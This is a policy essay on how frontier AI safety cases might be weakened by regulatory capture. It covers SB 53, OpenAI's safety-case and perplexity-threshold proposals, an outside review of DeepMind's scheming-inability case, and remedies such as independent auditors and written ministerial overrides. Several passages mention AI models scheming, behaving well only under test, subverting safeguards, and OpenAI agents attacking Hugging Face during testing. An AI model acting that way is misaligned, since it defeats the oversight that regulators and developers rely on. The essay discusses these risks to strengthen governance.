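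California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also relies on the developer's own framework. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident, but it doesn't set a maximum probability for such an incident. Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same figures. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use and how they apply them. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but a company with a lax framework could comply fully.

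*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before anyone writes stricter rules. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report concedes that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. If public bodies check the claims poorly, the state is left relying on trust in the companies.

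The report's list of contributors also shows how few people work on these questions. Since finishing their work on it, one writer has joined the California emergency agency that handles incident reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. The Carnegie Endowment discloses these moves, and they aren't evidence that anyone slanted the report. But people who help shape the rules are already moving both to government bodies that administer them and to companies that must follow them, as some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had expected.

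OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the EU's in a single document. This avoids duplicate work, but if officials in both places accept the company's criteria too readily, they will make the same mistake.

### Britain's missing thresholds

Britain has the best-funded testing body of this kind but no law on frontier AI for it to apply. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a House of Commons committee report published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Others include the lack of any power to demand access to models, require evidence of safety before release, or stop a deployment.

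The committee praised the AI Security Institute but stressed that it is not a regulator. The institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so it can't guarantee that a developer will act when their assessments differ. The committee wants the government to decide how much risk society should accept, answering to Parliament and taking advice from researchers, much as Chauncey Starr wanted for nuclear power. It also recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

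A duty to prevent harm would still require someone to decide how much prevention is enough. The committee also wants regulation to be more flexible so that it can keep up with the technology. If Parliament passed the duty without the missing thresholds, a future British regulator would have about as much discretion as HSE has over what is "reasonably practicable", but without the decades of practice that have narrowed HSE's discretion.

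### OpenAI's call for safety cases

The nearest thing to a safety-case regime in 2026 came from a company, OpenAI, which wrote on 28 September that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases. The requirement would apply earlier than most regulators of other technologies would intervene, with good reason, because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July during testing, well before any general release.

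The proposal also covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or its release to customers, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer could therefore have an excellent safety case for training a model without having one for selling it.

For now, OpenAI judges its own safety cases. In November it said that its decisions on whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a body of its own leaders, and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This wording does not commit OpenAI to a review. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject its advice. The board committee is the furthest of these bodies from commercial pressure, but it still belongs to the organisation that wants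 the model.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that every developer should prove its safeguards before crossing a capability threshold. At the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could reliably monitor what its model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

OpenAI would locate the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the *n* pieces of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For example, a model that gives every piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

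This numerical threshold depends on how each developer splits text into pieces. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one in 16. A developer that treats the word as one piece gets a perplexity of 16. Another developer that splits it into two pieces, each with a probability of one in four, gets a perplexity of 4, though its model is no better at predicting the word. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

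OpenAI has a commercial reason to want common limits. It paused training of its most capable models in September and cites the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for rules that also bind its rivals. Such rules could still be good for the public, and a company that wants every developer to meet a higher standard isn't asking anyone to accept a weak safety case. But OpenAI would supply both the measure and the first test for rules it has to meet itself.

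### Which way the pressure ran

Some of the pressure in these events is on the record, some rests on press reports, and some is only a suspicion.

| Pressure | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Industry officials sought 14 days of government access instead of 90 | Lighter review | Reported by BGR; the final order allows 30 |
| The Commerce Department's directive on Fable 5 | Stricter | Documented by Anthropic and confirmed by a US official |
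| Amazon's report about a jailbreak | Stricter | Reported by RANE; Amazon's motive is unknown |
| The White House's request to limit GPT-5.6 | Stricter | Reported; the wording is not public |
| Anthropic's private talks about lifting the controls | Lighter | Described by Cato; the content is not public |
| The request that the testing centre report to the White House | Unclear | Two unnamed former officials |
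| Punishment of Anthropic for political reasons | Stricter | Suspicion, based partly on the Pentagon's blacklist |
| White House changes to the centre's findings | Lighter | Suspicion, with no known example |
| Large companies keeping the framework secret to hold back rivals | Stricter for newcomers | Suspicion; the selective preview is reported |

In the best-documented case of government pressure, the White House blocked a model's release because it feared Chinese access, although ministers who invoke national security are usually expected to want models sooner. Industry pressure worked both for and against release. Companies wanted a shorter review, but Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and develops its own models, supplied the report that apparently led to the ban.

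OpenAI's lobbying could strengthen or weaken government review. The company has asked the federal government to strengthen the testing centre, and its policy proposals would write state laws such as SB 53 into federal law and then stop the states from regulating separately, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). With a strong centre, this approach could make review stricter and more consistent. If Congress blocked the states and left the centre with $10 million a year and no permanent head, companies would face less scrutiny than they do now.

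None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because nobody has shown that the industry repeatedly moved federal decisions away from the public interest. In June the government was tougher on the leading developers than they wanted, but the restrictions do not prove that it would resist pressure to approve a dangerous model. Officials were able to ban Fable 5 without publishing a reason, so they could also have approved it without one. Two companies had models under restriction in the same month, so at least one comparison could reveal favouritism if the government released what it found wrong with each model and what it accepted as a remedy.

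## Whether the risk is greater for AI than for other industries

Industries were influencing their regulators long before language models existed. Oil inspectors and cladding testers had wide discretion, as did the officials who restricted frontier AI models in 2026.

Metcalf (2025) argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. Metcalf is concerned with powerful organisations that use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Dickinson cites Metcalf for the view that AI and other high-tech industries are unusually exposed because they change quickly, know far more than their regulators and concentrate resources in a few firms. R Street, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. Baptists campaign against alcohol out of conviction, and bootleggers profit from the ban. R Street casts AI safety campaigners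 as the Baptists.

These writers mostly worry about strict rules that protect big companies from competition, whereas a regulator who accepts a weak safety case is too lenient. Evidence that companies can get strict rules written doesn't show that they can get weak cases approved. Still, Metcalf's conditions could help companies do both, since a developer that supplies most of the regulator's information can mislead it in either direction.

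Buhl and colleagues list much the same conditions as reasons to prefer safety cases to precise rules. They argue that safety cases suit an industry when rules are hard to specify and slow to change, when developers know more than the regulator, when the activity is dangerous, and when the developers are few and can afford the cost. They think most of this probably holds for frontier AI, though experts disagree about how dangerous it is. A legislature that followed this advice would tend to choose safety cases for the industries whose regulators find them hardest to judge. The advice could still be right, because officials who know too little to judge a safety case would also struggle to write a good rule, and a regulator with only a few developers to oversee can review each case more thoroughly.

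### What developers know

Drug regulators also rely on evidence from the companies they oversee, which usually run the trials of their own products. But the gap between what companies and regulators know is probably wider in AI. Buhl and colleagues note that developers see new results first, and that some of what they know is hard to pass on even if the law requires them to share it. Dickinson adds that even skilled officials may not know how companies adjust systems that are already in use. He cites a 2025 report by Congress's auditor that found a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise, partly because the government pays too little.

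Even developers don't understand in detail how their models work, but that isn't unique to AI either. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing exactly how they worked. Trials can still show whether a drug is safe enough, partly because a drug doesn't act differently when it is being tested.

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and reduce pollution only while a test was running. American regulators exposed this in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose, so investigators could find people who knew about it. An AI model might learn to behave well only in tests without its developer intending it or finding out. Even an honest developer would then mislead the regulator, and searching the company's files would not reveal the problem.

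### Judging a case without an agreed method

When there is no agreed method, reviewers have to define terms themselves, as they did in the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that the model was unable to cause "severe harm" through scheming, but didn't define severe harm. Elsewhere it had written that society should decide what counts as severe. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers therefore defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

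The reviewers also had to work out how rigorous the safety case should be. Car makers have a standard scale that rates a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to it and how well someone could control it. The reviewers applied this scale to Gemini and concluded that the case probably needed a high level of rigour. But they couldn't tell how many people would be exposed, because DeepMind had not said whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

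DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one. The reviewers gave two counterexamples that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike failure clearly meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, but one counterexample is enough to weaken DeepMind's premise.

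A regulator under pressure could adopt either DeepMind's theory or the reviewers' and defend its choice. However, part of the confusion arose because the reviewers had little contact with the company. A regulator with legal powers could have demanded the missing definitions and analyses.

Feakins and colleagues think the methods used in AI safety cases are themselves at fault. Advocates of safety cases for AI point to their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record doesn't support an AI safety case that leaves out the methods those industries rely on. They give the example of a published sketch that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect them.

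Someone must also decide which hazards the safety case should cover. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model trained towards slightly wrong goals is a hazard in itself, or only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. A developer that decides this for itself can leave out the hazards it would find hardest to address.

Their criticism persuasively identifies what is missing, but borrowing from older industries would supply only some of it. They cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reported cutting the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but there is no agreed way to convert it into a yearly probability of catastrophe. Driverless cars, which also depend on machine learning, have an easier benchmark, because a regulator can ask whether they are at least as safe as a human driver.

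### A few rich firms

Aviation regulators have already faced the problem of depending on one of a few powerful companies. Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the world's large passenger jets, and American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that US law has regulated corporations for centuries, often with considerable success, and proposes that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Dickinson gives a less encouraging example from the technology industry, in which California's legislators hurried through a privacy law in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot initiative and relied partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders. That law was about personal data, so the example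 supports Metcalf's view that the weakness extends to other high-tech industries.

### Speed

Flu vaccines change almost every year, and regulators accept the new versions without repeating the large trials behind the originals. This works because the manufacturer changes the strains and keeps nearly everything else the same. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make each model more capable than the last. The DeepMind reviewers point out that a model is more useful when it is aware of its situation, so the developer will be working to add an ability that the safety case relies on the model not having.

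Short product cycles also make delay more damaging to a developer. If a model leads the market for four months, a six-week review takes up about a third of that time. For a drug with ten years of exclusive sales, the same review would take up about 1%. An AI developer therefore has more reason than a drug company to press for a quick decision.

More staff would help with part of this. The DeepMind review took three months because its six members each worked on it for about a day a week. Six full-time reviewers could do the same work, roughly four person-months, in about three weeks. They would need longer to cover every serious risk, and some tests take time however many people run them.

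### Secrecy and the government as a customer

The Atomic Energy Commission made America's nuclear weapons while licensing civilian reactors, so safety regulators have held military secrets before. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys, and for the Nimrod aircraft it was both the customer and the judge of the safety case.

Frontier AI is unusual because the government may want the same model for military use that a company sells to the public. A safety case might describe flaws in the model's safeguards that a foreign spy could use. Feakins and colleagues say the idea of a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers, who have historically kept arguments about safety and security separate.

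Covid vaccines are a closer comparison for the government's role as a customer. The US government had ordered hundreds of millions of doses before the FDA decided whether they were safe and effective. In October 2020, despite White House resistance, the FDA published a requirement for a median of at least two months' follow-up after vaccination. A regulator can therefore insist on evidence even when the government is in a hurry for the product, at least when the regulator knows what evidence to ask for.

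### Harm that nobody can undo

Research on dangerous pathogens carries the risk most like that of an irreversible AI catastrophe, because an escaped virus can spread beyond anyone's control. Most AI failures would be easier to stop. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer, whereas a drug company can't take back the pills people already have at home. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies.

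Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the risk would seem infinite. They suggest that ALARP's test of gross disproportion eases this problem, but it does so only if the severity is finite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

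A yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ that an event kills all eight billion people amounts to an expected 800 deaths a year. If officials valued preventing each death at £2 million, ALARP would require a developer that could remove this risk to spend at least £1.6 billion a year doing so. Also counting the people who would have been born later could raise that sum enormously.

Irreversible harm also removes a check on lenient regulators, which is that they can lose their powers after a disaster. The UK Department of Energy lost its safety role after Piper Alpha, and the US government disbanded the Minerals Management Service after Deepwater Horizon. No inquiry would follow a catastrophe that killed everyone. Smaller accidents might give a warning first, but a regulator can't count on that.

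### When nobody can make a strong case

In most industries, a regulator that refuses a weak safety case can expect someone to submit a better one, but that may not be true of the most capable AI. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases for advanced future systems may require significant scientific breakthroughs, because nobody yet knows how to show reliably that a very capable model is safe.

A pessimistic forecast that AI safety researchers have debated assumes that, within four years of the forecast, companies build AI that outperforms top human experts at practically all intellectual work. It then gives those companies less than a 20% chance of making a "high-assurance" safety case, which might mean showing that a company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe, over its whole lifetime, is below 0.25%.

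The forecast gives two main reasons. To meet such a standard, a company would probably have to protect its models from the most determined operations of the world's most capable spy agencies. It would also have to deal with scheming, which tests can't easily rule out. The forecaster sees perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence turns out very favourable, in which case the probability of scheming might fall to about 3%. Reaching 0.25% would then take a further twelvefold reduction. Outside controls on the model might provide most of it, but the forecaster sees perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would be infeasible without making the company uncompetitive.

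The standard in this forecast isn't especially strict. Spread over 25 years, 0.25% is 10⁻⁴ a year, which is a thousand times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' example, and for a much worse event. The forecaster thinks safety cases for a 5% limit would be more viable, though still difficult. A regulator that found no developer able to meet 0.25% would obviously be tempted to raise the limit.

These probabilities are one person's judgements about systems that nobody had built. A more optimistic researcher in the same debate believes that, with a couple of years of careful work, developers could become more than 90% confident that a superintelligent system was safe by having each trusted system check its successor. Even that could fail the standard, because it leaves up to a 10% chance of being wrong, which is 40 times 0.25%.

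If the pessimists are right that no developer has a strong safety case, a strict regulator would have to refuse every leading model. Normally, a developer with a strong case gains when the regulator refuses a rival's weak one, so it has a reason to defend a high standard. Here, every developer would want a lower standard, and ministers could say that refusal would leave the country without the best AI. This pressure might lead an honest regulator, as well as a captured one, to approve weak cases.

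The regulator would have options besides blocking every model or lowering the bar for all of them. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases may need a narrower scope, such as one specific application instead of general release. They would also keep safety cases even if no one can yet make an adequate one, since a sufficiently dangerous system should wait until someone can. That is sound in principle, but the forecaster doubts that companies would wait unless governments or strong coordination forced them all to.

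### Earlier immature sciences

Regulators have dealt with dangerous technologies before anyone could measure the risks. Commercial nuclear plants began running in the United States in the late 1950s, but the first full study of the probability of a reactor meltdown there did not appear until 1975. Meanwhile, regulators relied on distance from cities, strong containment buildings and wide safety margins. Britain's first nuclear safety cases also date from a time when the science was new. Feakins and colleagues think some of the methods developed since then can transfer to AI.

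Governments have also stopped a whole category of dangerous work. In 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in 2017 after setting up a new review process. However, far less money was at stake than in frontier AI.

In both examples, distance or physical containment could limit the damage while scientists learned more. These protections are weaker for frontier AI. *Shaping new norms for AI* points out that AI is easy to deploy and that the internet removes geographic limits on it. Buhl and colleagues warn that future systems might deliberately subvert their safeguards, which reactors do not do. Regulators have dealt with immature sciences before, but seldom with so few ways to limit the damage if their judgement was wrong.

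### How much of the risk is special to AI

| Alleged difference | Closest counterpart | Difference | What would change this judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' information advantage | Drug trials | Degree | A regulator with full access and enough experts |
| No agreed method | Early nuclear power | Degree, but large | Standards that rival experts apply with similar results |
| Few, rich firms | Large passenger jets | Little or none | Proof that AI firms can defeat rules that bind Boeing or the oil companies |
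| Fast product cycles | Annual flu vaccines | Degree | Slower releases, or smaller changes between models |
| National-security secrecy | The Atomic Energy Commission | Little or none | Civilian regulators losing access to safety evidence |
| State as customer and judge | Military aircraft, Covid vaccines | Little or none | Governments becoming the main buyers of frontier AI |
| Irreversible harm | Research on dangerous pathogens | Degree; kind only if it is existential | Better evidence on whether such a catastrophe is possible |
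| No strong case attainable | Early nuclear power | Possibly kind | A convincing case for a highly capable model |

The judgements of "little or none" are the most reliable, because older industries offer clear examples. The judgements of degree depend on how experienced the comparison regulator is. The risk looks much greater for AI than under today's drug regulation, but only somewhat greater than for nuclear power in the 1950s. Nobody should be very confident about whether strong safety cases will prove unattainable, because that is a forecast about technology.

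None of this measures how often regulators give in. Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles about four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 for 27 known patterns of corporate capture, and found 249 instances. That count shows how often such patterns appear in coverage of AI policy, but without a similar count for another industry, nobody can say whether 249 is high. A fairer test would be to search coverage of drug approvals or offshore drilling for the same patterns.

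## Measures that limit the regulator's room to approve a weak case

A weak safety case usually gets approved only when the standard is low or easy to change, a reviewer accepts a thin argument, the reasons stay hidden, and nobody who could overturn the decision does so. Lawmakers can adopt measures against each of these failures without first finding out whether the pressure to approve comes from a developer or a minister. But the evidence for most of these measures is patchy, and several are easier to evade than they look.

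### Fixing the standard in law

If a legislature writes the risk objective into a statute, the regulator can't quietly relax it. The Dutch parliament did this for floods in an amendment to the Water Act that took effect in 2017. The amendment set a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of the main dikes, mostly between one in 300 and one in 100,000, and gave the authorities until 2050 to comply. An engineer who finds a weak dike has to report that it fails the standard, even if nobody can afford to strengthen it that year.

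The Netherlands has long records of water levels, which makes floods there unusually easy to legislate for. An AI law that set an objective of 10⁻⁷ a year should also specify the required confidence, though reviewers could still nudge the confidence score upwards.

A fixed number can also go out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many early legal thresholds for AI models missed the first "reasoning" models, although these were plainly at the frontier. Lawmakers had designed the thresholds before developers began using reinforcement learning at scale. Those thresholds relied on technical features of a model to determine whether a law covered it. A limit on the yearly probability of 1,000 deaths should age more slowly, however, because it doesn't depend on how developers build models.

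Where engineers understand a danger well, the law can go further and prescribe the test. American rules require the maker of a large airliner to show that a full load of passengers and crew can get out within 90 seconds through half the exits, so a regulator couldn't quietly accept two minutes. But the limit dates from the 1960s, and test volunteers don't stop to fetch their cabin bags, as some real passengers do. In frontier AI, the theft of model weights is a better candidate for a precise rule than scheming, because nobody yet knows how to show that a model isn't scheming.

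### Publishing the criteria and the reasons

Outsiders can detect favouritism only if they can compare a regulator's decisions with its standard. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases. Under these principles, the frequency of accidents that would kill 100 or more people should be no higher than 10⁻⁵ a year at a new plant, and inspectors need not press for further reductions once it is below 10⁻⁷ a year. ONR also publishes the criteria inspectors use to decide how severely to respond to a breach. ONR (2019) told a local stakeholder group that it had inherited an earlier version of these criteria from the Health and Safety Executive and found it inadequate for nuclear work.

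A duty to give reasons lets outsiders check individual decisions against such criteria, but only the decisions it covers. Britain's offshore regulations require the regulator to explain to an operator why each revision it demands is necessary (under *Power of competent authority in relation to safety cases and related documents*). This protects operators from arbitrary demands, but a regulator that had to give reasons only when it demanded revisions could save itself work by demanding fewer. A regulator of AI should also have to explain its approvals, including the weakest step in the argument and any reviewer's dissent.

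Officials can meet a duty to publish their reasons with stock phrases that would fit any case. Publishing the reasons can also show attackers a flaw in the safeguards. The regulator could publish its finding at once and hold back the details until the developer has fixed the flaw. Someone other than the developer should decide what is too sensitive to publish, because the developer has an interest in hiding embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones.

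### Separation, fixed terms and secure funding

Britain took offshore safety away from its energy department after Piper Alpha, and Japan made a similar change after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The agency that regulated Japan's reactors had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded that the industry had captured it. A separate Nuclear Regulation Authority took over in 2012, under a law meant to stop its staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority rejected a restart application for the first time, because the operator of Tsuruga 2 had the burden of proof and couldn't rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. The separation may not be the only reason for this strictness, since any regulator founded after a meltdown has good reason to be cautious.

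Making the regulator a separate agency removes one motive for leniency, but a minister can still threaten to dismiss its head. Fixed terms are meant to prevent this. Leaver found that American utility commissioners with longer terms reviewed prices more often, which is some evidence that fixed terms help. But Christopher Hanson lost his job at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission despite having a fixed term, and fixed terms also make it harder to remove a captured official.

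The regulator's funding should not depend on its verdict or on the speed of its review, as some of the FDA's funding did. A yearly levy on developers avoids this if it is fixed several years ahead and payable whether their models pass or fail. Politicians could still underfund the regulator by leaving the levy unchanged while the number of models doubled.

### Reviewers the developer does not choose

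Some of the best evidence on any of these measures comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

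Frontier AI developers are hiring their own auditors under the White House accord, which resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A government could fairly cheaply copy the arrangement that worked better there. The Gujarat result may not fully apply to safety cases, because two experts may honestly disagree about an argument, whereas anyone with the right instrument can remeasure smoke from a chimney. The auditors would also need access to the model and the complete safety case, including the kind of details that Google DeepMind's outside reviewers lacked.

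Extra reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers has an independent 40% chance of missing a serious flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is about 6%. If they rely on the same tests and trained in the same laboratory, that chance could be close to 40%. If the developer may choose which review to submit, extra reviewers make approval of a weak case more likely, because one of them will probably be generous. The regulator should therefore receive every review.

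The extra reviews also take time. If each team needs three weeks and they work one after another, three teams take nine weeks, about half of the four months that a model might lead the market. If they work at the same time, they take only three weeks, but the regulator needs three teams of scarce experts at once.

### Public-interest groups as a third party

Reviewers may come to share the regulator's outlook, or the industry's. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different kind of check in their 1991 article on "tripartism". They began by noting that regulation often works best when a regulator and a firm cooperate for years, with the firm obeying in good faith and the regulator forgiving honest mistakes. But long relationships and wide discretion also make capture easier. A government could make capture harder by moving its inspectors every few months, though it would lose much of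 the cooperation.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the relationship between the regulator and the firm and add a public-interest group to it. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in the negotiations, and have the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute. If the regulator failed to punish a firm that cheated, the group could take the firm to court, so a firm that wanted leniency would have to persuade both the regulator and the group.

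Suppose a developer would gain $100 million from the approval of a weak case, and winning over the regulator would cost it $30 million. If one public-interest group could sue, and winning it over cost another $40 million, the total would be $70 million and the developer would still profit. With three such groups at $40 million each, the total would be $150 million, and the developer would do better to fix its safety case. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted groups to compete for the role, so that one that grew too close to the firm could lose its place to another.

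An overzealous group could also turn every review into a lawsuit, which would destroy the cooperation that tripartism is supposed to preserve. In frontier AI, few groups could follow a technical safety case, and the experts they could hire may have ties to the industry. Members would probably need security clearance to read about exploitable flaws, which would let the government exclude critics it disliked.

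### Courts that can hear complaints about leniency

Companies can usually challenge an overly strict regulator in court. In Britain, a firm can appeal to a tribunal against a safety inspector's notice, and the judgment in *Rotary Yorkshire Ltd v Hague* describes this right as unlimited. An appeal suspends a notice that requires safety improvements, but a notice that stops dangerous work normally stays in force until the tribunal decides. The rule for stopping dangerous work would suit AI, because it would keep a model that the regulator had refused off the market during an appeal.

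People endangered by an approval often have no comparable right to challenge it in court. If they did, a lenient decision could be challenged even when the developer was happy with it. But judges will seldom find that a regulator has misread a word as loose as "adequate". They are better at checking whether it gave reasons, applied its published score or considered something the law excludes. The D.C. Circuit did the last of these when it ruled on cost in 1987. Court review is therefore much more useful when the regulator already has a published standard and a duty to give reasons. It can also be slow, and a developer could use it to delay a rival's model.

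### The German minister's override

In the earlier example of a model that could protect the electricity grid, a minister could openly exempt the model even though its safety case had failed. A written override makes this a legal procedure. The regulator records that the case is inadequate, and a minister who still wants to approve the model must personally make the decision and give reasons. Without such a procedure, a government that believes the country needs a model now will be tempted to make the regulator call the case adequate.

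Germany has used a similar procedure for mergers since 1973. The Federal Cartel Office considers only whether a merger would significantly impede competition, so jobs and energy security can't affect its decision. If it prohibits the merger, the companies can apply to the economics minister. In exceptional cases, the minister may authorise the merger if its benefits to the whole economy outweigh the harm to competition or if an overriding public interest justifies it. Switzerland's *Cartel Act* (1995) gives its government a comparable power.

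*Public Interest Considerations in Merger Control* (2016), an OECD note written by Germany, describes the limits on the minister's power to authorise a merger. The cartel office's finding about competition binds the minister unless new facts emerge or the finding is implausible. The minister therefore has to accept that the merger harms competition and argue that a benefit outweighs that harm. The benefit must be important, backed by concrete evidence and impossible to achieve in a way that harms competition less. The minister may not authorise a merger that would endanger the market economy.

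The Monopolies Commission, an independent panel of experts, must publish an opinion before the minister decides, and the ministry must hold a public hearing. Competitors, customers, employees' associations and publicly funded consumer groups can join the proceedings and appeal against the decision. These rights give them much of what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

By June 2016 the cartel office had reviewed some 45,000 mergers and prohibited about 200. Companies had asked for an override 22 times. Ministers granted nine requests, six of them only partly or with conditions, and refused six. Companies withdrew the other seven after the Monopolies Commission advised against them. Ministers had overridden fewer than one prohibition in twenty. The OECD note gives the German government's view that the procedure also protects the cartel office, because political pressure goes to the ministry instead.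 The figures can't show whether the cartel office ever softened a finding to avoid conflict.

The most notorious override of a prohibition allowed the power company E.ON to take over the gas company Ruhrgas. State Secretary Alfred Tacke authorised the merger in July 2002, although both the cartel office and the Monopolies Commission had opposed it, according to *Die Ministererlaubnis für den Zusammenschluss von Unternehmen*. The main reason given was the security of Germany's gas supply, as *Ministererlaubnis im Fall EDEKATengelmann* recounts. Tacke decided the case in place of the minister, Werner Müller, because Müller had worked in the energy industry. Both men later ran companies in the RAG group, which had sold its stake in Ruhrgas to E.ON. Such career moves make people suspect capture, though they don't prove that either man acted improperly.

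A court in Düsseldorf suspended the authorisation over faults in the procedure. The ministry repeated the procedure and approved the merger again, and the rivals who had sued settled with E.ON in January 2003. In 2016, the same court suspended the minister's approval of a supermarket merger between EDEKA and Kaiser's Tengelmann. REWE, a competitor, dropped its challenge after a deal gave it some of the shops. In both cases, the companies with the right to sue gave up their challenges once they had got something for themselves. A consumer group would probably have been harder to satisfy in that way. *Diskussionspapier Nr 114*, a German discussion paper, describes a wider debate about whether special interests rather than the public good had driven some of these approvals.

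Since June 2017 a minister who departs from the Monopolies Commission's opinion has had to give separate reasons for doing so. In 2019 the minister authorised a merger between the bearing makers Miba and Zollern against the commission's advice, and the public version of the decision set out which claims he had rejected. He rejected the companies' claim that the merger would save jobs because they hadn't shown that Zollern's bearing business would otherwise close, according to a government answer published by the Bundestag, the German parliament. He approved the merger for other reasons, including its value for green technology.

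The 2017 reform also made it harder for third parties to challenge an override in court. The government now considers that restriction excessive, according to a bill published by the Bundestag. The bill would again let third parties sue if an override affected their economic interests, according to *Mandanteninformation Kartellrecht* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm SZA.

### Overriding quickly and in secret

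The German procedure would be too slow for frontier AI. The cartel office's review takes at least four months, and the minister then has another four, by which time a new model might no longer be among the best. But an override can be much faster. In Britain, the most senior official in each government department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister's spending plan fails a test of legality, propriety, value for money or feasibility, the official must ask the minister for a written direction. The official then carries out the decision, and the minister bears responsibility for it, as the Institute for Government explains.

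In April 2025 the government took control of British Steel's blast furnaces in Scunthorpe within days of learning that their owner planned to close them. Civil Service World's *British Steel* reports that the official in charge, Gareth Davies, agreed with the decision but couldn't vouch for its value for money or feasibility in the time available. He asked for a ministerial direction, and the department published his letter and the minister's reply within days. An AI regulator might similarly need to say that releasing the model could well be right but that the safety case doesn't meet the standard.

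Scottish officials must also send a copy of such a direction to the Auditor General and the clerk of the parliament's audit committee, according to the Scottish Government's *Scottish Public Finance Manual*. This means that people outside the government learn of every override, even if the press doesn't report it.

Under *Part 3 Nuclear Regulation* of Britain's Energy Act 2013, ministers can give the ONR general directions but normally can't tell it how to decide a particular case. They can do so only in exceptional circumstances relating to national security, and only for nuclear security purposes, such as protecting a site from sabotage. On that wording, a minister couldn't order the ONR to accept a weak reactor safety case because the country needed electricity. Ministers must show each direction to Parliament or, if publishing it would harm national security, tell Parliament that it exists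 and when it was given.

Other British laws give ministers more freedom. The Space Industry Act 2018, for example, lets them order the spaceflight regulator to take or not take a particular action for reasons that include national security and relations with another country.

### An override that restrained nobody

A written override can do little to restrain the government. The US Endangered Species Act normally lets a committee of senior officials exempt a project only if, among other conditions, the project has no reasonable alternative and its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action. But if the defence secretary finds that national security requires an exemption, the committee "shall" grant it. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) points out that the law doesn't make clear whether the usual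 procedure still applies.

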